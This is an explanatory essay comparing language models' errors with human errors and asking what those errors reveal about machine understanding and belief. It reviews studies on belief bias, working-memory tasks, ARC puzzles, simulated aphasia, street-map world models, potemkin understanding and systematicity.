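|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
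| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

The content effect is the average advantage from having belief on the side of logic. For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, it is

½[(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] ≈ 0.348.

A score of 0 would mean that believability made no difference, and a score of 1 would mean that it decided every answer. But the score does not show how the model's errors differ from people's. People typically err by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When answering directly, Qwen3-14B accepted only 9 per cent of these arguments, but it rejected 39 per cent of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, a mistake that people make less often.

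Reasoning nearly removed the bias in these models, but it doesn't always do so. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose step-by-step reasoning classified an invalid argument for "No birds are cows" as valid.

Training can also make a model less like people by making it more logical. In classical logic, "2 + 2 is not 5" implies "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside", but hardly anyone would accept this inference in conversation. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* that reasoning models almost always accepted such inferences. Where logic and everyday judgement differ, models without reasoning training that were prompted to think step by step often came closer to everyday judgement than reasoning models did, even when both shared a base model. The researchers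 set the everyday standard themselves and didn't survey people, but the comparison still suggests that models' resemblance to people depends partly on what developers reward late in training.

### The same effect with different errors

In *CogBattery* (July 2026), the most extensive comparison so far, Hou, Jiang and colleagues adapted 13 psychological tasks to text, gave them to 54 open-weight models from 23 families, and compared the results with published human data.

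One of these tasks is the n-back, which psychologists use to study working memory. In the 2-back version, a person sees one letter at a time and responds whenever it matches the one two places earlier. In the sequence G, V, G, the last letter is a target. In B, K, K, the last letter is a lure, because it matches a recent letter but not the one two places earlier. People sometimes respond to lures, presumably because they remember the letter but not exactly when they saw it.

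The models received the letters as a numbered list and had to answer MATCH or NO MATCH for each new one. Like people, they answered MATCH more often for lures than for ordinary letters. But they accepted 33 per cent of the ordinary letters, compared with 7 per cent for people. People's acceptance rate was 37 percentage points higher for targets than for lures, while the models' was only 5 points higher.

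Suppose a person accepts 20 per cent of lures and 7 per cent of ordinary letters, while a model accepts 46 per cent of lures and 33 per cent of ordinary letters. Both would show a lure effect of 13 points, but most of the model's false alarms would have nothing to do with lures.

Forgetting can't explain the models' errors, because the earlier letters stayed in the prompt. Some models may have misunderstood the task, as Hu and Lewis found in an earlier study of the n-back. Others may have favoured one answer. Sixteen models gave the same answer nearly every time, but leaving them out barely reduced the excess of false alarms.

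Other tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop (name a colour and ignore a conflicting colour word) | Rise in errors caused by the conflict | 5 points | 37 points |
| Flanker (report the middle symbol in a row) | Rise in errors when its neighbours conflict | 6 points | 13 points |
| Digit span | Accuracy forwards minus accuracy backwards | 5 points | 42 points |
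| Word recognition | Unstudied words accepted because they relate to studied ones | 77% | 45% |

Larger models were not consistently closer to people. The nine with at least 27 billion parameters nearly matched people on the Stroop task, but their false alarm rate on the n-back task was 35 points higher than people's. Nobody gave the text versions of the tasks to people, so some of the differences may come from adapting the tasks to text. Hou and colleagues also tested no closed models, and only three of the 54 models reasoned before answering. Those three were the only ones that distinguished targets from lures better than people did, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

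A smaller study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), found a similar contrast in a game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. GPT-5 could always see its earlier moves, yet in one condition it scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added text with the same information. The people mainly had trouble remembering their moves, whereas the model had trouble using information shown only in images.

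### Writing programs that make the same mistakes

Comparing error rates doesn't reveal what rule a person or model followed. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such rules from wrong answers to puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

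Like Brown and Burton with subtraction, LeGris and colleagues treated an error as the result of a small change to a correct procedure. They took a program that solves the puzzle and had a language model edit up to eight lines to reproduce a particular wrong answer. They kept the edited program only if its output matched that answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. They found such a program for 49 per cent of the human errors they analysed, and for 51 to 63 per cent of the errors made by two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

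In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the rarest shape red and the others blue. A program that colours the rightmost shape red produces the most common wrong answer. Its rule fits the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues call this attribute misselection, meaning the solver performs the right operation but bases it on the wrong feature. A language model sorted the programs into seven categories of error, plus one for programs that fitted none of them. Attribute misselection accounted for 45 per cent of the human errors that the programs reproduced. Another 12 per cent came from leaving out steps, 11 per cent came from using the wrong transformation, such as a reflection instead of a rotation, and 22 per cent fitted no category.

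Attribute misselection was also the most common error for the models, at 43 to 64 per cent. For both people and models, the programs behind the errors tended to be simpler than the correct ones, and many fitted only some of the examples. When a person's rule fitted only some of the examples, it fitted the first ones more often than the last, but among the models only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed this pattern. Puzzle difficulty also differed between people and models. The rank correlation between their success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between pairs of models.

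LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors on 56 puzzles that people and every model sometimes got wrong. The classifiers used only the operations that each program had gained or lost. Their score (the AUC) is the probability that they rank a random machine error as more machine-like than a random human error on the same puzzle, so guessing would score 0.5. They scored 0.65 to 0.69 overall, and 0.68 to 0.77 on GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort. On the two set-ups that were more accurate than people, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing.

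The errors of the better models may therefore resemble human ones quite closely, but counts of operations may be too crude to reveal the differences. The method also misses about half of the errors and can't find rules longer than the correct program. In a test on 148 planted errors of known types, it categorised 76 per cent correctly at best. It failed mostly because different programs can produce the same grid. For the same reason, a program that reproduces someone's answer may not be the rule that person followed.

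### Damaging a model to imitate a stroke

Patients with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, make characteristic mistakes when they name pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, tried to produce similar mistakes by damaging LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters. They chose one of its 40 layers and a share of the units in it, and replaced each weight w connected to those units with

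w′ = w(1 + ε),

where ε is a random number with a mean of zero. They repeated this with different layers and amounts of noise, which produced about 37 million naming attempts.

The researchers compared the model with 88 patients on 175 pictures. For each type of response, they calculated a rank correlation to see whether the pictures that most often led patients to give that response also most often led the model to give it.

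| Response | Example for a picture of a cat | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "spoon" | 0.44 |
| No response | – | 0.42 |
| Related in meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Nonword that resembles the target | "cag" | 0.35 |
| Related in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 |
| Related in sound only | "mat" | 0.11 |
| Invented word unlike the target | "blorn" | 0.08 |

The correlations for the last two types were not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues had predicted this, because LLaVA chooses words partly by their meaning but has no stage that puts together their sounds. The prediction makes the result more convincing, but the confidence intervals for "dog" errors (0.17 to 0.46) and "mat" errors (−0.04 to 0.26) overlap, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The correlation for "mat" errors also reached 0.27 in the layer where they matched best.

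The nonwords give a reason not to infer a shared process from matching errors. Yang and colleagues think that patients produce them when they fail to assemble a word's sounds, whereas the model produces them when it fails to select a word. Both have trouble with the same pictures, but for different reasons. Excluding failures to respond, the patients' most frequent type of error was never the model's.

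### Judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Critics of language models argue that some of the models' errors are unlike any that people make. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 both misjudged "Fish fishermen catch eat worms", which is grammatical and means that the fish that fishermen catch eat worms. Both also misjudged "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until you try to work out what it compares. People make mistakes with such sentences too, but Dentella and colleagues point out that people can correct themselves on reflection.

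Other researchers, including Hu and Levy, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests its ability to describe grammar, which is a different skill from using it. Many fluent speakers would struggle to explain what is wrong with a sentence. One alternative is to compare the probabilities a model gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical variant.

Dentella and colleagues responded by testing comprehension instead. A typical question was whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". The seven models averaged about chance level, although GPT-4 got 83 per cent right. Of 400 people, 51 made no mistakes. The comprehension test answers the objection about verdicts, but the models are now old, and their average is a poor guide to the best of them. Many of the errors were also not systematic. When each question was asked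 three times, even the most consistent model gave the same answer every time to only 83 per cent of them.

### Three explanations of a match

When a model makes a human-like error, it may be using a process that people also use. Or the task may lead any competent system to the same mistake. Or the model may be imitating human text that contains the mistake, as when it repeats a popular myth.

The best way to test whether a model's errors imitate people's is to train a network without human text. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The training problems were artificial questions about the order of items, and one ordering was much more common than the others. When the researchers then gave the networks statements that reversed this ordering,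 their immediate answers mostly still followed it, but the networks usually answered correctly if they could first reason through the statements.

People who read statements about the weights of nine animals made more mistakes when the statements contradicted the real order. Language models showed much the same effect on subjects such as the populations of US states. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject, the model's immediate answers were more accurate when the statements agreed with reality than when they reversed it. Reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed statements in 98 of the 110.

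Networks can therefore develop this kind of bias without copying people's mistakes. But the researchers designed the training to teach the networks both a familiar ordering and a way to reason from statements. Large language models may still have acquired the bias by copying.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the error may have another source: valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises, and so true conclusions. A model could therefore learn to associate validity with truth even if nobody in its training text had made the mistake. They found that the directions for "valid" and "plausible" in the models' activations were similar, and that editing activations along one could change judgements about the other. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites related work that traced belief bias to particular attention heads, components that move information between tokens.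 These results help explain how the models produce the error, but they don't show whether the models first learned it by imitating people's mistakes.

Researchers can change a task to test whether its demands cause the errors that people and models share. LeGris and colleagues note that puzzle designers tend to put simpler examples first, so a rule that ignores a later exception will fit the first examples whether a person or a model proposes it. If people's rules still fitted the earliest examples after researchers shuffled the order, the cause would more likely be how people search for rules. The picture-naming study would need a similar check, because long or unfamiliar words might be hard for any system, and shared difficulty of this kind could also raise error consistency.

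A shared process should also predict further errors. Russin and colleagues tested two opposite predictions about which comparisons cause more errors. If a system has learned an ordering, it should find items that are far apart easier to compare, such as the sizes of a windmill and a toaster rather than a windmill and a truck. If it has to reason from new statements, distant items should be harder to compare, because linking them takes more steps. They found both patterns in people and in 15 of 18 language models.

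They then intervened on the small transformers. Erasing the direction that encoded the familiar ordering removed the bias towards it but left reasoning mostly intact. Disabling two attention heads in each network impaired reasoning but not answers about the familiar ordering. Brain damage can have comparable effects. Rodents with damage to the hippocampus have trouble making inferences about orderings they have learned, and patients with prefrontal damage have trouble reasoning from statements in a scrambled order.

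This is good evidence that people and these networks both have two separable ways to solve such problems. It is much weaker evidence that people and networks work alike in any detail, since an attention head is very different from a brain region. Almost any system that can both remember an ordering and read a new one might show these patterns. When the process is described this abstractly, it is hard to tell whether people and networks share it or just face the same task demands.

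### What a mismatch shows

If a model and a person make systematically different errors under the same conditions, some part of the process behind their answers must differ. This doesn't show that the model has no representations. A model that accepts ordinary letters as matches in the n-back task may represent every letter correctly and fail only to compare the right positions. LLaVA's errors can depend on what words mean even though it doesn't represent their sounds as patients do.

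Hou and colleagues measured the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. It was 0.71 for people but only 0.57, not much better than chance, for models when they stated their confidence in words. When the researchers instead used the probabilities that the models gave to the two possible answers, the figure was 0.76 in the 41 models with enough data, slightly better than for people. The models had information about which answers were likely to be right, but their stated confidence mostly failed to reflect it. Whether this information amounts to a representation depends on whether the models use it, which the experiment did not test.

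## What errors show about understanding

Understanding requires a connected grasp of a subject, so a classifier might have a state that means "snake" without understanding snakes. The classifier might have no information about what snakes eat, how they move or why a rope can't bite. An error can therefore count against understanding even if the system represents everything in the question correctly.

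### From concepts to principles

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) divides understanding into three tiers. One is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different forms of the same thing. For example, a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to indirect descriptions of it and to pictures of it.

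State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to form facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Models sometimes reach principled understanding suddenly, an effect known as grokking. For a long time a network seems only to memorise its training examples, then it starts to do well on new ones, and its internal complexity usually falls.

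Different errors are evidence about different tiers of understanding. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so it misapplied a concept it had. A model that gives the wrong date for someone's birthday is missing a fact. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger when subtracting knows the digits and their differences, but not the principle of borrowing. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that models keep using simple rules of thumb alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. A crude error may therefore show only that a crude mechanism produced that answer.

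Whether an error counts against understanding also depends on what understanding is. Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of account in *Machine understanding*. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists of what a system can do. On model-based accounts, it consists of what the system has inside, such as an accurate model of the subject, and test results are only indirect evidence of understanding.

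They illustrate the difference with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from

d = ½gt²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because its formula ignores air resistance. On a model-based account, EQUATION still has the deeper understanding, since it contains the relationship between time and distance. An ability-based account can reach the same verdict by asking about new cases. If LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres.

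Because EQUATION ignores air resistance, it should overestimate how far objects fall, and by more for a feather than for a stone. A system with a good but simplified model of falling would make the same errors. So the number of errors is a poor guide to understanding unless we also know what kind they are.

### Why an exam works for people

Exams rely on the assumption that people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways. A teacher can't ask every possible question, but a good exam is designed to catch those misunderstandings. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that the same exam may be useless for a system that misunderstands things in other ways.

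Suppose we want to know whether someone understands leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. If people only ever get this wrong by thinking that every fourth year is a leap year, or that years ending in 00 never are, then two questions are enough to tell whether someone understands the rule.

| How the person or system answers | 1900 | 2000 | 2036 |
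|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the correct rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counts every fourth year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excludes all years ending in 00 | No | No | Yes |
| Remembers well-known years and otherwise answers "no" | No | Yes | No |

A person who answers correctly for both 1900 and 2000 must have the correct rule. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. The system in the last row also answers both correctly, but it gets 2036 wrong.

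In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, f* is the correct interpretation, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people have. A keystone S is a smallest set of questions such that

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

The guarantee does not hold if f is outside F_h. A system has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every keystone question correctly but has the wrong interpretation. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades.

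Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They took a correct definition as a sign of understanding, because we normally assume that someone who can define a haiku understands what one is. The models' definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked the models to classify, write and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly identified them as not rhyming.

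Another test checked whether the models were consistent. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether its output was an example.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
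| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The figures for writing and editing are plain error rates, but the researchers doubled the error rates for classifying and incoherence so that guessing would score 1. The average classification score of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27 per cent of the examples wrong, which is bad but not as bad as it looks.

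The incoherence scores suggest that the models fail in different ways. GPT-4o contradicted its own earlier answers about a third of the time, so it seems to have had no settled interpretation of many concepts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, almost never contradicted itself but was no better than most of the others at using the concepts. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini (0.16) and o3-mini (0.03), also had low scores. Perhaps reasoning replaces an unstable interpretation with a stable one that is sometimes wrong, which would be closer to how people misunderstand things. The scores could also be low because models asked for any example of a concept give an easy one.

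### Are definitions a fair test?

Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own) but fail to find one in a simple game, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. To address this objection, Mancoridis and colleagues repeated the analysis with models that had also classified several examples correctly, and found that these models did only slightly better on further examples.

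Another objection is that people might find the tasks hard too. Some examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and judging whether a post shows a particular bias is partly subjective. The researchers respond with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. These are convincing individually, but we can't tell from them how often people who can define a concept would fail the same tasks. Without that figure, the study shows that the models often can't apply concepts they can define, but not that their misunderstandings are unlike ours.

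The evidence from an automated version of the test is more doubtful. A model answered a standard exam question, wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Such disagreements occurred about 31 per cent of the time across nine models. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because a judge that understood the concept would have graded correctly. But people also misgrade work on subjects they understand, so some of these cases could be slips.

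### A street map that could not exist

A city is a more demanding test of understanding, because its streets have to fit together. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as "N, NW, E". The networks learned to predict the next turn without a map. Nearly all of their top predictions were legal turns, and one network found the shortest path 97 per cent of the time.

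However, legal turns are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. Columns are so rarely full that a program picking them at random would make a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, but it would contain no information about the board.

They proposed two better tests. Compression tests whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that have the same destination and have reached the same intersection. Distinction tests whether the network accepts some continuation after one route that it rejects after another when the two have reached different intersections. A perfect map would score 1 on both. The shortest-path network scored 0.10 on compression. A network that learned from random walks around the city scored almost perfectly on distinction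 but only 0.50 on compression.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers. To check whether a correct map with occasional mistakes could explain these streets, they took valid routes and mislabelled turns at random, as often as the network made errors. The map they drew from these routes was much closer to the real one.

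The networks also performed badly with detours. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-path network's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. With 10 per cent of turns replaced, it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk network was far more robust and still completed about half of its routes when three quarters of the turns were detours.

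### Losing one's place on a good map

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas published *World Modeling in Transformers*, which changed how we should interpret these errors. They found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. Simple probes could also usually predict which intersection a turn would lead to.

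The researchers then edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. In 93 per cent of 200 test cases, the network chose the turn that was right for the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so 8 per cent of the time when they used the states of random intersections instead. The network therefore uses its representation of where the taxi is to choose turns. It also has a "goal compass" that favours turns towards the destination.

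The network's routes implied an impossible city because it sometimes misrepresented the taxi's position on a largely correct map. It encodes thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap. On long rides that are still far from the destination, which were extremely rare in training, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then become more active, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

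Vafa's team had tested whether random mislabelling could explain the impossible map, but losing track of the taxi's position would produce a different kind of error. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. They also looked at pairs of routes that met at the same intersection, including 94 that had failed the compression test. In every pair, the network had placed the taxi correctly at the end of both routes but failed later, on difficult continuations.

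The result doesn't extend to the other networks. In the two that learned from shortest paths or slightly altered shortest paths, the researchers could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections. These networks do have a goal compass, so they seem to represent the direction of the destination but not much of the street layout.

The disagreement is partly about what a model of the world is. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model by a network's internal states. They point out that a program could perfectly predict the next board position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues define a world model by the sequences a network accepts. Their definition is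 reasonable for deciding whether to rely on the network's directions, but less reliable for finding out why those directions go wrong.

### Bad understanding or none

A driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is open has a false mental map of the city but still understands the city to some extent. The driver makes consistent mistakes, planning several routes over the bridge and expecting the same journey times each time, and can correct all of these plans after learning that it is closed. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can rest on false representations. Supporters of this view point out that scientists use frictionless planes to understand real slopes.

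If no map, even an inaccurate one, could explain a system's answers, there is less reason to think the system has even a poor understanding. But ruling out understanding on this basis can be premature. The random-walk network produced routes that fitted no possible city, although most of its internal map was right.

Planetary orbits are a harder case. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later study by Vafa and others, trained a network to predict how planets move. It did this very accurately. Newton explained such orbits by a force that weakens with the square of the distance:

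F = Gm₁m₂ / r².

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers tested whether the network had learned something equivalent by checking how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. Its predictions of force didn't follow Newton's law, and a program that searched for a formula to fit them found a nonsensical one.

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets decades before Newton explained them, and he clearly understood something about them. According to Chen and colleagues, one view is that a model with Newton's laws is deeper than one with only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws can be derived from Newton's. The network may likewise have a shallow understanding of how planets move without understanding why they move that way. Its strange force law may not even be a false belief about gravity, because the network may not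 have needed to represent force to predict the orbits.

### Abilities that should come together

Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks don't explain it. A network that handles the first sentence but always fails on the second makes a systematic error, which shows that it lacks systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

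Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued in *Nature* in 2023 that they had met this challenge. They trained a network on many tiny artificial languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions. For example, "thrice" repeats a disc three times, "surround" puts one disc on both sides of another, and "after" swaps the order of two phrases. The phrase "red surround blue after blue thrice" should give blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The real experiments used invented words, and the network had to work out their meanings from a few examples.

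Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. The network handled "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but across all the ways of assigning words to colours, it gave the intended answer to the phrase with red only 46 per cent of the time. Of 100 randomly generated phrases, it was always right on 51 and always wrong on 25.

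The network's success also depended on details that shouldn't matter. It got the phrase right 62 per cent of the time when the colour it had to use in a new combination was green, but only 16 per cent of the time when it was yellow. In training, the instructions had always produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word for producing a disc eight times, though less well than words for fewer repetitions, but it couldn't learn one for producing a disc nine times or only once. Outside this range, it failed even when the correct answer was in the prompt and it only had to copy it.

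We would expect these errors from a system that had learned familiar cases and not a general rule. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a network without any instructions that produced four discs, it couldn't reliably produce four. They didn't give the new phrases to people, but it is hard to imagine someone who can repeat a disc three times and five times being unable to work out how to repeat it four times. The network is small and specialised, though, so we can infer little from its failures about the systematicity of today's large language models.

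### Strange intelligence

Some philosophers think critics draw much too broad a conclusion from odd errors. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and they consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments in which it works. They argue that nobody can place all intelligent systems on a single scale without making arbitrary choices, because there are so many possible goals and environments.

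Unless intelligence falls on a single scale, an absurd mistake by an AI system shows only that it has a blind spot, not that it is far below us. People see optical illusions that a differently built observer might find ridiculous, but we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. AI systems have a very different structure and history from ours, so we should expect them to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

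By 2026, AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics, yet *The Model Says Walk*, published that year, found that six of seven language models favored walking to the car wash over driving there. Those six may not be able to do original mathematics, so these results don't show both extremes in a single model. But they do show that an AI's failure on an easy question in one area is an unreliable guide to what it can't do in another.

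Chilson and Schwitzgebel are just as cautious about successes, and don't think a high score on an IQ test shows broad ability. Their argument is persuasive about general intelligence but does less to defend the claim that a model understands a particular subject. If a model can't write a poem that rhymes ABAB, its ability to prove theorems is no reason to think it understands rhyme schemes.

### Is it a fallacy to count failures?

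In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that language models have beliefs, desires and understanding. They use the term "performance–existence fallacy" for treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks cognitive capacities. Children, for example, contradict themselves, make things up and ignore questions, but nobody doubts that they have minds.

A critic might reply that the models' errors are worse than a child's. Someone who says the capital of Missouri is St. Louis has made an ordinary mistake, but someone who says it is "grilled cheese sandwiches" doesn't seem to have understood the question. Cappelen and Dever accept that such an answer can undermine our confidence, but only until we find an explanation, such as the person having misheard. They also discuss models that fail at tasks we find very easy, and argue that what we find easy depends on the conditions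 in which our abilities evolved. People see a hollow mask as an ordinary face because nearly all the faces they meet are convex. A language model's training may likewise determine which conditions are normal for it.

Poor performance can still be evidence that a system lacks understanding. Suppose that a writer who understands rhyme schemes gets one wrong 5 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't gets it wrong half the time. A single failure is then ten times as likely from the writer who doesn't understand them. The comparison with children shows that failure isn't proof, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a reason to think that an AI model that understands rhyme schemes may fail much more often than a person who does. If a strange system that understood them would also fail half the time, its failure would not be evidence either way, but somebody still has to show that such a system would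 fail that often.

### When competence can excuse an error

Cognitive scientists often distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly still knows how to add. The distinction is useful, but if we could blame every failure on some unknown obstacle, we could credit any system with any competence. For example, we could claim that LOOK-UP understands gravity and fails on 2.5 seconds only because of some such obstacle.

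To excuse a system's error, we should identify an obstacle and predict that the system will succeed without it. Any help we give must not supply the ability we are testing, as Clever Hans's questioners did when their faces cued him to stop tapping. The only way to help LOOK-UP with 2.5 seconds is to add the answer to its list, so the excuse fails.

Cappelen and Dever give a better example. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. When Cappelen and Dever changed the puzzle so everything fitted in the boat, ChatGPT still gave the usual series of crossings. When they asked it to read carefully and not assume it had seen the puzzle before, it put everything in the boat. The reminder hinted that the puzzle was unusual but didn't explain how, so inattention is a fair description of the original mistake.

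The excuse doesn't work for Lake and Baroni's network. A limited memory might explain why the network can't repeat a disc nine times, but not why it can't repeat a disc once. Its failures depend on the range of lengths it was trained on, and Goodale and Mascarenhas found no sign that it has a general rule that some obstacle keeps it from using. Calling every unfamiliar length an abnormal condition would be circular. Cappelen and Dever deny that their argument is a "blank check" for explaining away any failure, although they offer no general rule for deciding which failures to excuse.

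The excuse only partly works for the taxi network. The researchers strengthened the signal for which intersection the taxi was at, but they didn't indicate which streets led away from it, so the network's improvement supports the claim that it knows the streets. The improvement doesn't excuse the network's failure to keep track of the taxi, because the researchers did that part for it.

Whether the network understands Manhattan depends on the account of understanding. On a model-based account, its accurate map counts strongly in its favour. But Chen and colleagues observe that we might hesitate to say someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they regularly misapply it, even if their brain encodes it correctly. On an ability-based account, a network that fails more than a third of its trips under heavy detours has a limited understanding of the city, however good its map is.

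## What errors show about having a mind

The taxi network represents where the taxi is, sometimes wrongly, and on some accounts it understands Manhattan, but it may still have no beliefs about the city. Theories of belief differ so much that the same error can be evidence of a mind on one theory and evidence against one on another.

### A false state or a failed prediction

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right role in producing behaviour. On this view, an error is evidence of a belief if a false state of this kind best explains it. The taxi network is a promising case, because its illegal turns came from misrepresenting where the taxi was. The models that miscounted a chicken's legs are a weaker case, because an association may explain their answers just as well.

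Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires to a system based on its behaviour. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. The system needs no particular kind of internal state, but its behaviour must be organised enough for beliefs and desires to explain it.

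The best-known version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguished three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. We take the physical stance when we trace the energy through its circuits, the design stance when we follow its program and assume that every part works, and the intentional stance when we work out the best move given its goals and information and expect it to make that move. The computer is an intentional system if the intentional stance predicts its moves well. Dennett thought the prediction would be the same whether we called the computer's information "beliefs" or something else.

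The intentional stance presumes rationality. If we say that a mouse believes there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right, but allow that it might do something utterly stupid, we can't predict what it will do. According to Dennett, when a prediction fails, we first change the information or goals we ascribed, for instance by supposing that the person didn't hear us or doesn't know English. Only then do we question the person's rationality. In extreme cases we give up the intentional stance and predict from patterns we have observed in the person's responses, which is a kind of design stance.

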